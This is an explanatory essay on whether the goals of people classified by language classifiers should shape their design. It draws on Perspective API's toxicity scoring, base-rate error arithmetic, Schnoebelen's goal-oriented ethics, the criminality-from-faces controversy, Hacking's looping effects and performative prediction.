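# Should the stated goals of the people it classifies shape a language classifier?

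## What is a classifier of people, and where do its builders' goals enter it?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each case it receives to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter, for example, puts each incoming email in the inbox or the junk folder. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) wrote that public bodies can use classifiers to decide who gets housing assistance or unemployment benefits, and that banks can use them to decide who gets credit.

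The people who commission, design or run a classifier (its builders) want something from it. So do the people whose lives its outputs change, many of whom never use it and may not know it exists. In 2017 the linguist Tyler Schnoebelen argued that ethical design has to include the goals of these affected people alongside those of builders and users. A goal here is a state of affairs that someone wants to achieve, maintain or avoid. Whether he was right depends partly on the technical question of how much of a classifier anyone's goals can shape, because if the data determined everything, there would be little to consult anyone about.

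### Words, texts and people

Some language classifiers label words. A part-of-speech tagger, for example, marks "run" as a verb or a noun depending on the sentence. Others label whole texts, such as by topic or as abusive or harmless. Others label people, using what someone has written to estimate their age, risk of suicide or likelihood of repaying a loan.

A label on a text often affects the person who wrote it, whereas a wrong guess about a verb rarely hurts anyone directly. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, describe automated moderation as classification that leads to decisions such as removing a post, blocking it in certain countries or taking down an account. The person who wrote the post loses the audience or the account, so a program meant to sort comments can in practice sort commenters. It also affects the targets of abusive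 comments, who are harmed when the program misses the abuse.

### One comment, from purpose to action

Perspective API is a useful classifier to follow from start to finish because researchers have studied it closely. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 as a free service that scores the toxicity of comments websites send it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service processed 500 million requests a day at its peak and that the New York Times was among the publishers that built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service.

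Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a classifier built to identify abusive comments so that publishers can give commenters feedback, make moderators' work easier or let readers filter what they see. A publisher might have wanted something else from its comment section, such as more comments or fiercer argument. Nobody could choose between these goals just by studying an archive of old comments.

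"Less abuse" is too vague a goal for a computer to learn, so builders choose something more definite for it to predict, called the target. Jigsaw chose toxicity and defined it as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment "likely to make someone leave a discussion". That definition includes the goal of keeping people in the conversation. It also assumes that toxic comments drive readers away, which Hartmann and colleagues dispute. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, and a Twitter study in which toxic conversations had larger reply trees than others. Builders still have to decide which readers matter, because a comment that makes some leave can draw others in.

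The difficulty is plainer in hiring. People roughly agree on what spam is, as Zuiderveen Borgesius observes, but a company that wants software to find "good" employees must first decide whether that means the ones who sell most or the ones who are never late. If poorer employees live further out and so arrive late more often, a punctuality target counts against them however well they do the rest of the job. Better prediction would not solve this problem. Hardt and Recht (2021) imagine, in their machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, an employer with a perfect estimate of the hours each applicant will work over the next five years. A rule that accepts everyone above a certain number of hours would make no errors by its own standard, but it would disadvantage anyone likely to take the parental leave the company offers.

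Builders also choose the categories. Besides toxicity, Perspective scores comments for insult, profanity, threat, identity attack and a few other attributes. A publisher that tolerates swearing but not threats needs clear distinctions between them. Hartmann and colleagues found only one-sentence definitions, with no account of how the attributes relate to one another or whether the set is complete. Asking the public does not settle the distinctions either. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants who all agreed that a comment was toxic still disagreed about whether it was, say, a threat or an insult.

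Next the builders need labelled examples. People read comments and label each one, and the model learns to reproduce those labels, so the labellers' instructions become the working definition of the target. Perspective's public definition of a toxic comment required it to be both rude and likely to drive people off, but Hartmann and colleagues report that the labelling scheme accepted either. A rude remark that bothered nobody could therefore enter the training data as toxic.

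The choice of labellers matters too. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw had three groups of American raters label the same comments, one identifying as African American, one as LGBTQ and one as neither. The raters' identity made a statistically significant difference to identity-related annotations. The team then trained models on each group's labels, but no one could tell from the comments alone which model a website ought to run. Such disagreement is normal. Participants in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* differed in some way on 85% of comments, so a builder who trains on the majority label takes a side in most of those disputes.

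Builders can also use past decisions as labels instead of using labellers, but the labels then reflect the aims and prejudices of whoever made the decisions. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that did this in the 1980s. Its program, trained on old admission files, discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, just as the admissions staff had. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) describes a hiring system at Amazon that learned from managers' past choices and reproduced their preference for men, even though its builders had left gender out of the data. The paper also describes a medical classifier whose builders used the cost of a patient's care, which is easy to look up, as the label for how ill the patient was. This label worked against African American patients, whose access to care had historically been different.

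Even training, which looks like the one purely mathematical stage, can produce models that are about equally accurate but classify the same text differently. Gomez and colleagues trained one toxicity model 40 times on the same examples, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and some of the model's starting values. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published reference model. On roughly 30% of texts, at least two of these versions gave opposite answers. A text counts toward that figure even if only one version disagrees with the other 34, so any two versions would on average disagree less often. But the versions disagreed even on some texts that human raters had judged unanimously, and they disagreed more often on statements about race (38%) than on misogynistic or misandrist ones (20%). The choice of version therefore affects whose posts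 are removed, and average accuracy gives no reason to prefer one version over another.

The finished model returns a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, describes the score as how likely a reader is to perceive the comment as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection of comments that was half toxic and half not, and in their view a score does not correspond to how severe a comment is or how much raters agree. The score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the value above which the system acts. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, the documentation of a comment system for news sites, gives 0.8 as the default. Researchers have often used 0.7, often without reporting it.

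The last step is acting on the score. On a site running Coral's software, a commenter whose text scores above the threshold gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, the software holds it for a human moderator, who accepts or rejects it. Another site could use the same score to delete the comment immediately and suspend its author. A commenter flagged by mistake would lose a few minutes on the first site and could lose their account on the second.

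Some actions based on a classifier's output affect people far outside comment sections. AI developers have used Perspective to remove "toxic" text from language models' training data. Perspective flags African-American English too readily, so the filter removes more of that dialect than of others. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the resulting models understand its speakers less well.

Newer classifiers such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take their definition of harmful content from a written instruction each time they run. A website can now change the target and the categories in an afternoon, without labeling new examples. Hartmann and colleagues point out that whoever writes the instruction then decides what counts as harm. Few of these writers keep careful records of what they wrote.

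### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a case the classifier wrongly flags, and a false negative is a case it should have flagged but didn't. Suppose 1,000 people each post one comment, and 20 of the comments are abusive. The classifier catches 90% of the abusive comments and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable ones.

| | Abusive | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 (false positives) | 67 |
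| Passed over | 2 (false negatives) | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The classifier is right about 949 people out of 1,000, an accuracy of almost 95%. But 49 of the 67 people it flags, nearly three in four, did nothing wrong. This happens because abuse is rare, so a small share of the many innocent people outnumbers nearly all of the few abusive ones. If only 2 comments in 1,000 were abusive, the same classifier would flag about 50 people wrongly for every 2 it flagged rightly. A program that never flagged anyone would be more accurate in both situations, but it would catch no abuse.

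Tests can hide this. In a test on 500 abusive and 500 acceptable comments, the same classifier flags 450 abusive comments and 25 acceptable ones, so about 95% of its flags are correct. A publisher who saw only that result would overestimate the share of correct flags in a comment section where abuse is rare.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the number of wrongly flagged people in the table from 49 to 10 but raises the number of missed abusive comments from 2 to 8. Total errors fall from 51 to 18, and accuracy rises above 98%. The 39 commenters who are no longer flagged are better off, and the people who receive the six extra abusive comments are worse off. The change improves accuracy only because accuracy counts every error as equally bad. Hardt and Recht give a formula for the best threshold, which depends on how common the target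 is and how bad someone judges each kind of error to be. Data can show how common the target is, but people have to judge the errors, and a builder who simply maximises accuracy has assumed that both kinds are equally bad.

False positives can also affect some groups more than others, which a count of errors across all comments would not show. In Jigsaw's early evaluations, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which Perspective was more likely to score harmless tweets by drag queens as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists.

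### Who acts, and on whom

Many of these choices depend on who will use a classifier's output and on whom, so it would help if researchers wrote that down. In *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?*, Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) checked whether they do. They searched the abstracts and introductions of 49 highly cited papers on hate speech detection and related tasks for explicit statements of six elements. Three concern people: the data subjects, whose texts the system analyses; the data actors, who are meant to act on its outputs; and the model owners, who control it. The others are the machine learning method, how people are meant to apply it, and the purpose it serves.

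Two annotators used these elements to work out how each paper framed its purpose. A paper could have several framings, and the 49 papers received 76 framing labels. By far the most common was "vague identification", which applied to 34 papers. In these, the researchers propose to detect hateful content, usually to fight hate, without specifying who will act on the detections or how. In one example, a 2019 paper by one of the study's own co-authors, the team labelled some 13,000 tweets to improve hate speech detection but did not say who would use the results. About 64% of all the labels were vague, and only around 15% described a clear practical use. Another 16 labels marked papers with an openly scientific aim, which the study counts as clear.

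The sample is small, and the annotators' agreement was moderate (0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Builders of working products may also be more specific about their intended users than research papers are, as Jigsaw was when it named commenters, moderators and readers. But later builders use the datasets and methods in highly cited papers, which mostly don't specify an intended user.

An earlier study of automated fact-checking, *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* (Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos, 2023), has better figures on the people acted upon. It recorded how often researchers' accounts of what their systems were for named each kind of data subject (people whose texts the system would analyse) and data actor (people who would act on the result). Social media users were the most frequent data subjects, at 25%. Adding up all the kinds shows that at most about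 half of the accounts named any data subject, and at most about a third named any data actor.

Fact-checking research has since moved away from replacing people. Among 102 papers from 2023 and 2024, Chamoun and colleagues found full automation in 7.8% of framings, down from 22% in the earlier sample. Assistance to outside fact-checkers rose from 18% to 27.5%, and vague framings also became more common. An automated system sorted the newer papers, and it makes enough mistakes on single papers that only the broad trends deserve much trust. Even a framing with all six elements identifies only the data subjects and what the researchers hope to achieve, not what the data subjects want.

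## What is the argument for including affected people's goals?

Schnoebelen (2017) argues in *Goal-Oriented Design for Ethical Machine Learning and NLP* that leaving out what the people a classifier affects want is an ethical failing. He wrote the paper for the first workshop on ethics in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language.

Schnoebelen deliberately defines goals broadly. Someone who has never heard of a loan-scoring program has no opinion about its threshold, but she may want to buy a car, and the program can make that harder. He also includes people whom a system would affect if it were built, so the question of whose goals count arises before anyone writes code.

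Schnoebelen uses goals to bring together three traditions in ethics. Virtue ethics is about character, and builders who regularly talk to people about their goals develop a habit of noticing them, which is a virtue. Deontology is about duties, and he thinks builders' greater power gives them greater duties to the people they classify. Consequentialism is about outcomes, and whether an outcome is good for someone depends largely on what that person wanted. He thinks computational linguists should consider all three traditions but needn't decide which comes first.

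*Principled Frameworks for Evaluating Ethics in NLP Systems* (2019) argues instead that the field must first work out how to decide what "right" means, because researchers currently evaluate themselves on measures they chose. Schnoebelen doesn't need to settle this in easy cases, where all three traditions condemn the same project. But suppose a classifier prevents a great deal of abuse and slightly inconveniences a few people who never agreed to it. A consequentialist would probably run it, while someone who thinks builders need those people's consent would not. Listing everyone's goals describes this disagreement without resolving it.

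### Problems with no correct answer

Schnoebelen says that in a simple project, a team identifies the people concerned, writes down their goals and makes a plan. Some complex projects can be split into several simple ones, but a wicked problem can't, because people's goals are clear enough but fundamentally in conflict. In his example, a traffic planner wants a highway to reduce congestion, and residents don't want it to cut their neighbourhood in half. Better engineering might make the road quieter, but no calculation can show whose goal to judge the plan by.

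The term "wicked problem" comes from *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) by Rittel and Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley. They argued that science had developed to deal with "tame" problems, the opposite of wicked ones, whereas in a pluralistic society there is no undisputable public good for a policy to serve.

Schnoebelen borrows only part of their idea of wicked problems, which have other properties that classifiers share to different degrees. Rittel, in *On the Planning Crisis* (1972), says that planners get only one attempt, since nobody can build a factory, see how it works, then demolish it and start again. A builder can change a classifier's threshold in minutes, but a person who lost a job because of the old threshold can't undo the loss.

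Schnoebelen accuses his own profession of avoiding wicked problems. He writes that builders often ignore the groups who would reveal how wicked a project is, because those groups are hard to reach or have inconvenient goals, and this makes the project look simple. He offers no evidence of how common this is. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that about half or more of researchers' accounts of fact-checking systems named no data subject. That fits the accusation, but researchers can leave people out through habit as easily as to avoid trouble.

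Somebody still has to decide between conflicting goals, and Schnoebelen accepts that this takes an act of authority, which he doesn't consider inherently unethical. But he says it is usually unethical to dismiss the claims of affected people, who are already at a double disadvantage: they have fewer options within whatever system the builders produce, and few technologists come from their communities.

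### The argument in steps

Schnoebelen doesn't set out his argument formally, but it amounts to this:

1. Many language classifiers sort people, and the results change what those people can do. *Argued*, with examples from policing, lending and housing.
2. The people sorted have legitimate goals, even when the category is "criminal". *Assumed.*
3. These goals can conflict with the builders' goals so deeply that no design is correct for everyone, and somebody has to choose. *Argued*, using Rittel and Webber's idea and two illustrations.
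4. Whoever chooses usually does wrong by dismissing affected people's goals. *Argued*, from the power builders have and the harm their errors can do.
5. Most builders come from privileged backgrounds and have trouble imagining these goals. *Asserted*, with a reference to a newspaper article by the AI researcher Kate Crawford.
6. Builders therefore have to ask people what their goals are. *Assumed.*

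The argument depends on the word "legitimate." Without it, every classifier that stops someone from doing what they want would count as a wicked problem, yet few people would call email filtering one just because spammers object to it. Schnoebelen doesn't say which goals are legitimate or who decides. He presumably doesn't mean a thief's goal of escaping detection, though a thief can also want a fair trial or a job after prison.

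The argument's largest gap is between claiming that affected people's goals matter and claiming that those people must be asked about them. Schnoebelen's main example shows this gap, since he could say a good deal about the goals of the people involved without asking any of them.

### A classifier of faces

Schnoebelen's example classifies faces rather than language. He chose it because he expected most readers to find it plainly wrong. In *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, Wu and Zhang (2016) tested whether a computer could tell convicted criminals from other men by their faces.

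Wu and Zhang collected 1,856 ID photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, with no facial hair or scars. They used a program that searches the web to find 1,126 photographs of men they took to be law-abiding, from truck drivers to professors. Of the 730 photographs of "criminals", a city police department supplied 400 under a confidentiality agreement, and public security authorities had published the other 330 as pictures of wanted suspects. Wu and Zhang nevertheless described all 730 men as convicted.

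Wu and Zhang cropped each photograph to the face and upper neck and removed the colour. They then trained four kinds of classifier and tested them on photographs not used in training. The best, a neural network, put 89.51% of the men in the right group. Labelling every man law-abiding would have scored 61%. On average, the men in the criminal group had a more curved upper lip, inner eye corners closer together and a narrower angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Wu and Zhang took the results as evidence that a computer can infer criminality from a face. They added that an algorithm, unlike a human judge, has no emotions, prejudices or fatigue.

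Schnoebelen sums up the project's goal as improving safety by having computers detect criminality in people's faces, which is the perspective of people worried about safety. He argues that however often the builders improve the model, it will always classify a group of people as criminal-looking who reject the definition and its consequences, which makes this a wicked problem. He also distrusts the labels, because it is safer to assume that police data are biased than balanced.

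Schnoebelen cites research on how much behaviour depends on circumstances to counter the category's suggestion that some people are simply bad. In a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, theology students in a rush to give a talk did not stop to help a stranger, even when the talk was about the Good Samaritan.

His objection applies even if the classifier works. Many people would probably be marginally safer, he says, but nobody has built a system with no false positives, and the innocent men it flagged would be much worse off. Police might harass them, and employers, shops and banks might turn them away, until some could hardly live within the law. Everyone else might come to believe that people who look bad are bad.

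### Wu and Zhang's reply

Crawford called the study "literal phrenology" in The Intercept's *Troubling Study Says Artificial Intelligence Can Predict Who Will Be Criminals* (2016), referring to the pseudoscience of reading character from the skull. *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, by Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov, placed such work in the history of scientific racism.

Wu and Zhang wrote in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* that their only motive was to learn whether a machine could acquire humanlike first impressions of faces. They said they had picked criminality as an easy test case, a choice they now thought unfortunate, and had expected the results to refute physiognomy, the belief that faces reveal character.

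They conceded that treating a court conviction as the truth about a man was "a serious oversight", and that they should have warned readers about possible bias in the data. They regretted using the word "physiognomy". They also apologised for being unable to control for social class, and guessed that accuracy would fall if they could. They pointed out that they had never advocated the method for law enforcement, and they strongly opposed any practical use of it. But they rejected the insinuation of racism, and still held that machine learning is neutral and can help to correct human prejudice as well as reinforce it.

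If their account of their motives is right, Schnoebelen attributed to them a goal they didn't have. He inferred it from their publications, without asking them. His argument still holds, since a police force could adopt the method whatever its inventors wanted. The episode also slightly supports his view that people are bad at guessing each other's goals.

### What a flag would mean

The reply also includes a calculation. Wu and Zhang objected that journalists had taken the classifier's success rate of about 89% as the chance that a flagged man would break the law. That reasoning ignores the base rate, which is how common offenders are to begin with. They used three figures: the classifier flags 89% of offenders, it wrongly flags 7% of other men, and 0.36% of men are offenders, which they took from China's crime rate. The chance that a flagged man is an offender is the share of men who are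 flagged offenders divided by the share of men who are flagged at all:

(0.89 × 0.0036) ÷ (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) = 0.0439, or 4.39%

For 100,000 men, the figures work out as follows.

| | Offenders | Other men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 320 | 6,975 | 7,295 |
| Passed over | 40 | 92,665 | 92,705 |
| Total | 360 | 99,640 | 100,000 |

Wu and Zhang hoped this would put their critics "at ease", since a flagged man is unlikely to be an offender. But the same table supports Schnoebelen, because the classifier flags about 22 other men for every offender it catches. The low probability protects those men only if the people who see the flag understand it and do nothing.

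A flag raises the estimated chance that a man is an offender from 0.36% to 4.39%, about twelvefold, so some people would have a reason to act on it. A bank that loses little by turning away innocent customers might find it useful. The classifier looks harmful on balance only when someone also counts the goals of the 6,975 men, who want to open accounts and go about their business.

The 0.36% is rough, because a country's crime rate isn't the same as the share of its adult men who are offenders. Even if the true share were 2%, about 79% of flagged men would be innocent.

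Anyone can guess that an innocent man doesn't want to be treated as a suspect, so none of this shows that builders have to interview the men.

### Photographs from two sources

Even the 4.39% is too high if the classifier never detected criminality. Bowyer, King and colleagues point out in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (2020) that all of Wu and Zhang's photographs of criminals came from police sources and all the others from the web. If the two sources differed consistently, the classifier could have separated the photographs by source without learning anything about crime.

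In a small experiment to show how this can happen, they trained a simple classifier to tell police mugshots from ordinary photographs in a public collection, using 1,721 of each. It correctly classified about 96% of the pictures held back from training. Then they gave it 689 photographs from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction. The classifier labelled 63% of them criminal.

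The experiment used different photographs, so it shows that the way researchers collect pictures can produce high accuracy, but not that it did in Wu and Zhang's study. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random in one of their own checks, average accuracy fell to 48%, so the classifiers weren't succeeding just by fitting noise in a small sample. But that check doesn't show whether the classifiers were detecting differences between the men or between their photographs.

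One possible difference is smiling. Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from a university course, notes that a smile straightens the upper lip and spreads the corners of the mouth, which would explain two of the three facial measurements. People also tend to choose flattering pictures for websites. Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for smiles, and that their Chinese students and colleagues saw the faces in the law-abiding group as more relaxed, not smiling. But a relaxed expression isn't a fixed facial feature either.

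Bowyer and colleagues also argue that the label "criminal" makes no sense. They imagine five photographs of one person: before any thought of crime, while planning one, after committing it, in prison and after release. Whoever builds the classifier has to decide which of these show a criminal. Labelling all five "criminal" assumes that people are born with criminal faces. Applying the label only from a later photograph onwards assumes that the plan, the act or the conviction changed the person's face.

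The association between faces and crime persists in newer systems. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) tested Google and OpenAI models that work with both images and text. The models generally refused to guess from a picture whether someone was gay, but often agreed to alter a face to make it look gay or straight. The paper also found that image generation can perpetuate bias about criminality.

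The technical critique only partly helps Schnoebelen's argument. It gives a strong reason not to build the face classifier, but that reason doesn't depend on anyone's goals. A project that fails on technical grounds is a poor test of whether builders need to consult people. A better test would be a classifier that works reasonably well and that many people want.

### Loans, gender and a misleading tender

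Schnoebelen's language examples come closer to that, although he gives each only a few lines. He wrote that several companies were developing models that used people's language to decide who should get a loan. Such a model can exclude people because of how they sound or write, even if nobody intended any racial bias. He also cites research on linguistic profiling in housing, and on American courts that ignored crucial testimony because the witness spoke a non-standard dialect.

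The lender reasonably wants its money back, and the applicant reasonably wants a decision based on her finances rather than her grammar. She might also know something useful to the lender, such as that she writes quite differently to friends than to a bank.

Programs that guess a writer's gender usually begin by dividing everyone into two groups. In 2014, Schnoebelen and two colleagues showed that even highly accurate models of this kind describe people inadequately. People who build these programs generally say they want to understand people, and Schnoebelen asks for what purpose. An advertiser and a linguist studying dialect might need different categories, or might not need gender at all. Following Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, he holds that any set of categories favours one point of view and erases others.

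In Schnoebelen's last language example, an unnamed oil-rich country invited proposals for measuring opinion on social media about government projects such as a new stadium. Several American consulting firms tried to respond, but the tender stayed open for more than a year, which suggested to Schnoebelen that they couldn't find NLP specialists willing to take the stated goal at face value. He writes that the real purpose later turned out to be identifying dissidents. The same classifier could serve either purpose, since it could total the favourable and unfavourable posts to convey public opinion, or give the police a list of critics if the names were kept.

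Schnoebelen cites no source for the story, so readers can't check it. A similar case is better documented. In 2018 the New York Times reported on the consulting firm McKinsey's analysis of how the Saudi public viewed the government's austerity measures. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2018), which summarised the newspaper's account, the analysis found that three people led the criticism and allegedly named them. Saudi officials then reportedly arrested one, imprisoned two relatives of another and shut down the third's Twitter account. McKinsey said it was "horrified" that the government might have used its report to silence dissidents, and denied working in tandem with the government (BusinessLIVE, *McKinsey ‘horrified’ its report on Saudi Arabia’s policies used*, 2018).

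The tender is an awkward example for anyone who wants builders to rely on stated goals. Schnoebelen warns that the goals people state may not match how they will use a system, or even what they want. He was writing about clients, but affected people can mislead too. Someone who sends threats might tell an interviewer that he values open debate. Asking the affected people would also have endangered critics of the government, who would have had to identify themselves. If Schnoebelen is right about why the tender stayed open, the specialists who kept away saw the danger just by imagining the worst use of the system, without consulting anyone.

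### Advice for builders

Schnoebelen wants to give builders something more definite to do than "thinking harder". He suggests starting with a premortem, a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein. At the beginning, team members imagine that the project has ended in disaster and describe what went wrong. Ideally they do this out of concern for the people affected, but Schnoebelen thinks it helps even if they mainly worry about public relations.

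Builders should also ask managers and executives why they want the project. He lists five replies that should put them on alert:

- Everyone else is doing it.
- Nobody else is doing it.
- It makes money.
- It's legal.
- It's inevitable.

A project defended with one of these replies may still be ethical, but he considers all five terrible justifications, and the first two together would justify almost anything.

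Next, builders list the people affected. They note which groups the training data include and leave out, who will use the system, and how bad a false positive or a false negative would be. The list should also include people affected when another system uses the output as its input. For Perspective, a list limited to people in comment sections would miss the speakers of African-American English affected when developers use it to filter training data.

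Schnoebelen also borrows a test from Cathy O'Neil, who coined the phrase "weapons of math destruction" for models that are opaque to the people they affect, influence important parts of life such as work or credit, and can do real damage. Finally, builders ask which values the technology serves and which it neglects. Schnoebelen suggests starting with freedom, peace, security, dignity, respect, justice and equality. A project centred on security may be bad for equality, and he wants builders to be open about such conflicts, including with the people affected.

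A team could do nearly all of this without speaking to anyone it classifies. Even explaining a conflict of values to affected people doesn't involve asking them anything. Schnoebelen says only in his conclusion that "we talk to people about their goals", to learn which conflicts compromise can solve and when to abandon a system. He also wants builders to educate communities so that people can voice their goals.

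### Why ask?

His explicit reason for asking is that privileged builders have trouble imagining other people's lives. This is a good reason to distrust the builders' guesses, but a lender could also address the problem by reading research on borrowers or hiring people who have been refused loans.

In an earlier, fuller argument, Rittel wrote that the knowledge needed for a wicked problem is spread among many people, and that those who know most are usually the ones a solution will affect. He concluded that planners should ask them and not the experts. He called this a "symmetry of ignorance", because nobody knows better simply by having a degree or a high position. He admitted that he was exaggerating on purpose.

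The argument is stronger for some questions about a classifier than for others. A speaker of African-American English probably knows which phrases its speakers use in a friendly way, but she is no better placed than anyone else to estimate how often a model mistakes those phrases for abuse, because that requires testing the model on labelled data.

Rittel's other reasons don't depend on special knowledge. Nobody wants to be "planned at", he wrote, and people revolted against American urban renewal projects because others had imposed them, however pleasant the buildings were. Each step of a plan also involves a judgement about what ought to happen, which professional expertise can't justify. These judgements are more likely to come into the open if other people take part, and the same could be said of the judgement involved in choosing a classifier's threshold.

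Peter Levine, who writes about civic life, agrees with Rittel and Webber's account of social problems but doubts that it is enough to justify democratic participation. One could equally conclude from it that some problems have no solution, that people who disagree should leave each other alone, or that experts need better methods. Levine's case for participation also rests on the belief that it is good for communities to govern themselves. Someone who doesn't share that belief may reasonably look for alternatives to participation.

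He also thinks it can be hard to get people to take part. The processes he favours make gradual improvements and involve everyone, including the police and state officials. People who see those institutions as the problem may not want to join. Similarly, someone who thinks a classifier shouldn't exist may see little point in a meeting about where to set its threshold.

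## How does classifying people differ from other prediction?

In Schnoebelen's argument, people are a special case. A meteorologist and a bank both sort cases into categories, make mistakes and choose thresholds, but nobody thinks the meteorologist has obligations to the clouds. Four differences might explain why the bank has obligations to its applicants: people respond to being classified, predictions about people often change what happens to them, the categories are open to dispute, and people can object.

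### People respond to their labels

The philosopher Ian Hacking studied how classifying people changes them, and how those changes then force the classification to change. He called this the looping effect. In an essay for the London Review of Books, he illustrated it with multiple personality, a diagnosis that a few psychiatrists began to make around 1970.

More and more unhappy people then developed the symptoms. The first patients had two or three personalities each, but within a decade the average was 17, and this became part of the standard picture of the disorder. Therapists began encouraging further personalities to appear. Psychiatrists also settled on a cause, early sexual abuse that the patient had forgotten, and patients then recovered memories of it. In 1986 Hacking wrote that people with multiple personalities could never have their own bars, as gay people did, but in 1991 he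 visited such a bar.

Hacking breaks the story into five parts:

- **The classification:** multiple personality, which psychiatrists then called a disorder.
- **The people:** those who were unhappy or unable to cope.
- **The institutions:** clinics, a professional society with annual meetings, weekend training for therapists, and afternoon talk shows.
- **The knowledge:** what experts and the public took to be facts, such as that 5% of the population had the disorder.
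- **The experts:** the professionals who produced this knowledge, judged it and used it on patients.

These parts reinforce one another. Someone who had seen a talk show about the disorder could arrive at a clinic already knowing what kind of memory to look for, and her case could then serve as evidence at the next training weekend.

Hacking argues, without accusing the patients of faking, that multiple personality was not "a way to be a person" in 1955 but was one by 1985, when people understood themselves through it and dealt with friends, employers and doctors accordingly. He thinks the same of high-functioning autism, although he accepts that people with it existed before it had a name. A category can therefore be accurate and still give people a new way to live.

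Most language classifiers affect people less dramatically. If a site holds back a comment, the commenter learns at most that the software scored it as toxic, and may choose a different word next time. Hacking's remarks on bureaucracy offer a closer comparison. Schools use official criteria to decide which children get special services, and those criteria in turn define who counts as autistic, for example. A credit score that follows someone for years could have a similar effect if she comes to see herself as a person with bad credit.

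In *Interactive Kinds*, Khalidi (2010) argues that such loops also occur outside the human world. Some 15,000 years ago, people began to treat tamer wolves differently from the rest and to breed from them. Over many generations the animals became even tamer, until people needed new categories for them, first dogs and later golden retrievers. More recently, after governments classified marijuana as an illegal drug, growers hid their crops and bred much stronger strains, and botanists now disagree about whether the plant is one species or several.

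Hacking had considered a similar example. Doctors act against the bacteria that cause tuberculosis because of how they classify them, but he argued that "it is the vaccine that kills, not our words". Khalidi answers that the same is true of multiple personality, since the label did little until therapists used it to treat people in a particular way. Hacking also pointed out that microbes don't know what anyone is doing to them. But many of the patients he described didn't know the theory behind their diagnosis either, and wolves became dogs without understanding what people were doing. Khalidi concludes that a loop doesn't require awareness, though awareness speeds it up, since a person can react to a label within days while a species may take thousands of years.

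Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, argues that many human categories don't loop. An HIV diagnosis changes a patient's life and may bring stress and stigma, but it doesn't change what HIV is or how doctors recognise it. Tsou calls this kind of effect classificatory feedback. A true loop requires many people to change in the same way, and by enough that experts have to revise the category. He accepts that this happened with hysteria and multiple personality, but thinks it is much rarer than Hacking suggests.

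Tsou argues that a category stays stable if it picks out people who share biological properties. Depression is an intermediate case. A large international study found the same core symptoms everywhere, including sadness, anxiety and lack of energy. But headaches and dizziness are more typical of patients in China, and guilt of patients in Western countries. Tsou thinks looping can create such local subtypes without changing the core symptoms.

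Tsou's defence is little help to someone building a text classifier, because "toxic commenter" and "good credit risk" have no known biological basis. They are closer to the categories he calls purely conventional, such as "widow" and "liberal". The distinction between feedback and looping is more useful. Looping matters to scientists because it limits how long their knowledge stays true. But the HIV patient has the same stake in an accurate test whether or not doctors revise the category, so any duty to her must come from what the classification does to her life. Responding to a label cannot be enough to create a duty either, since wolves changed in response to how the first dog breeders classified them, and the breeders did not have to consider the wolves' views.

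### Predictions that change what they predict

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe his argument in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, a survey of research on predictions that influence what they predict.

Three economists answered Morgenstern in 1954. If a published forecast of a candidate's vote share sways some voters, the actual share depends on the forecast. A graph of the actual share against every forecast from 0 to 100% must, if it has no jumps, meet the diagonal line where forecast and result are equal. At least one forecast would therefore come true even after publication.

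Machine learning long ignored the problem, because its standard theory assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped that assumption. They write θ for the numbers that define a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results once people act on that model's predictions. They then judge the model by its performative risk:

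PR(θ) = the expected value of ℓ(Z; θ), where Z is a case drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss, a penalty for each wrong prediction. The performative risk is the average penalty on the cases that the model has helped to produce. The model affects this average both by making the predictions and by changing the people they are about.

A model can then be good in two ways. A *performatively stable* model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of any model. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction, and borrowers can take the place of the coin.

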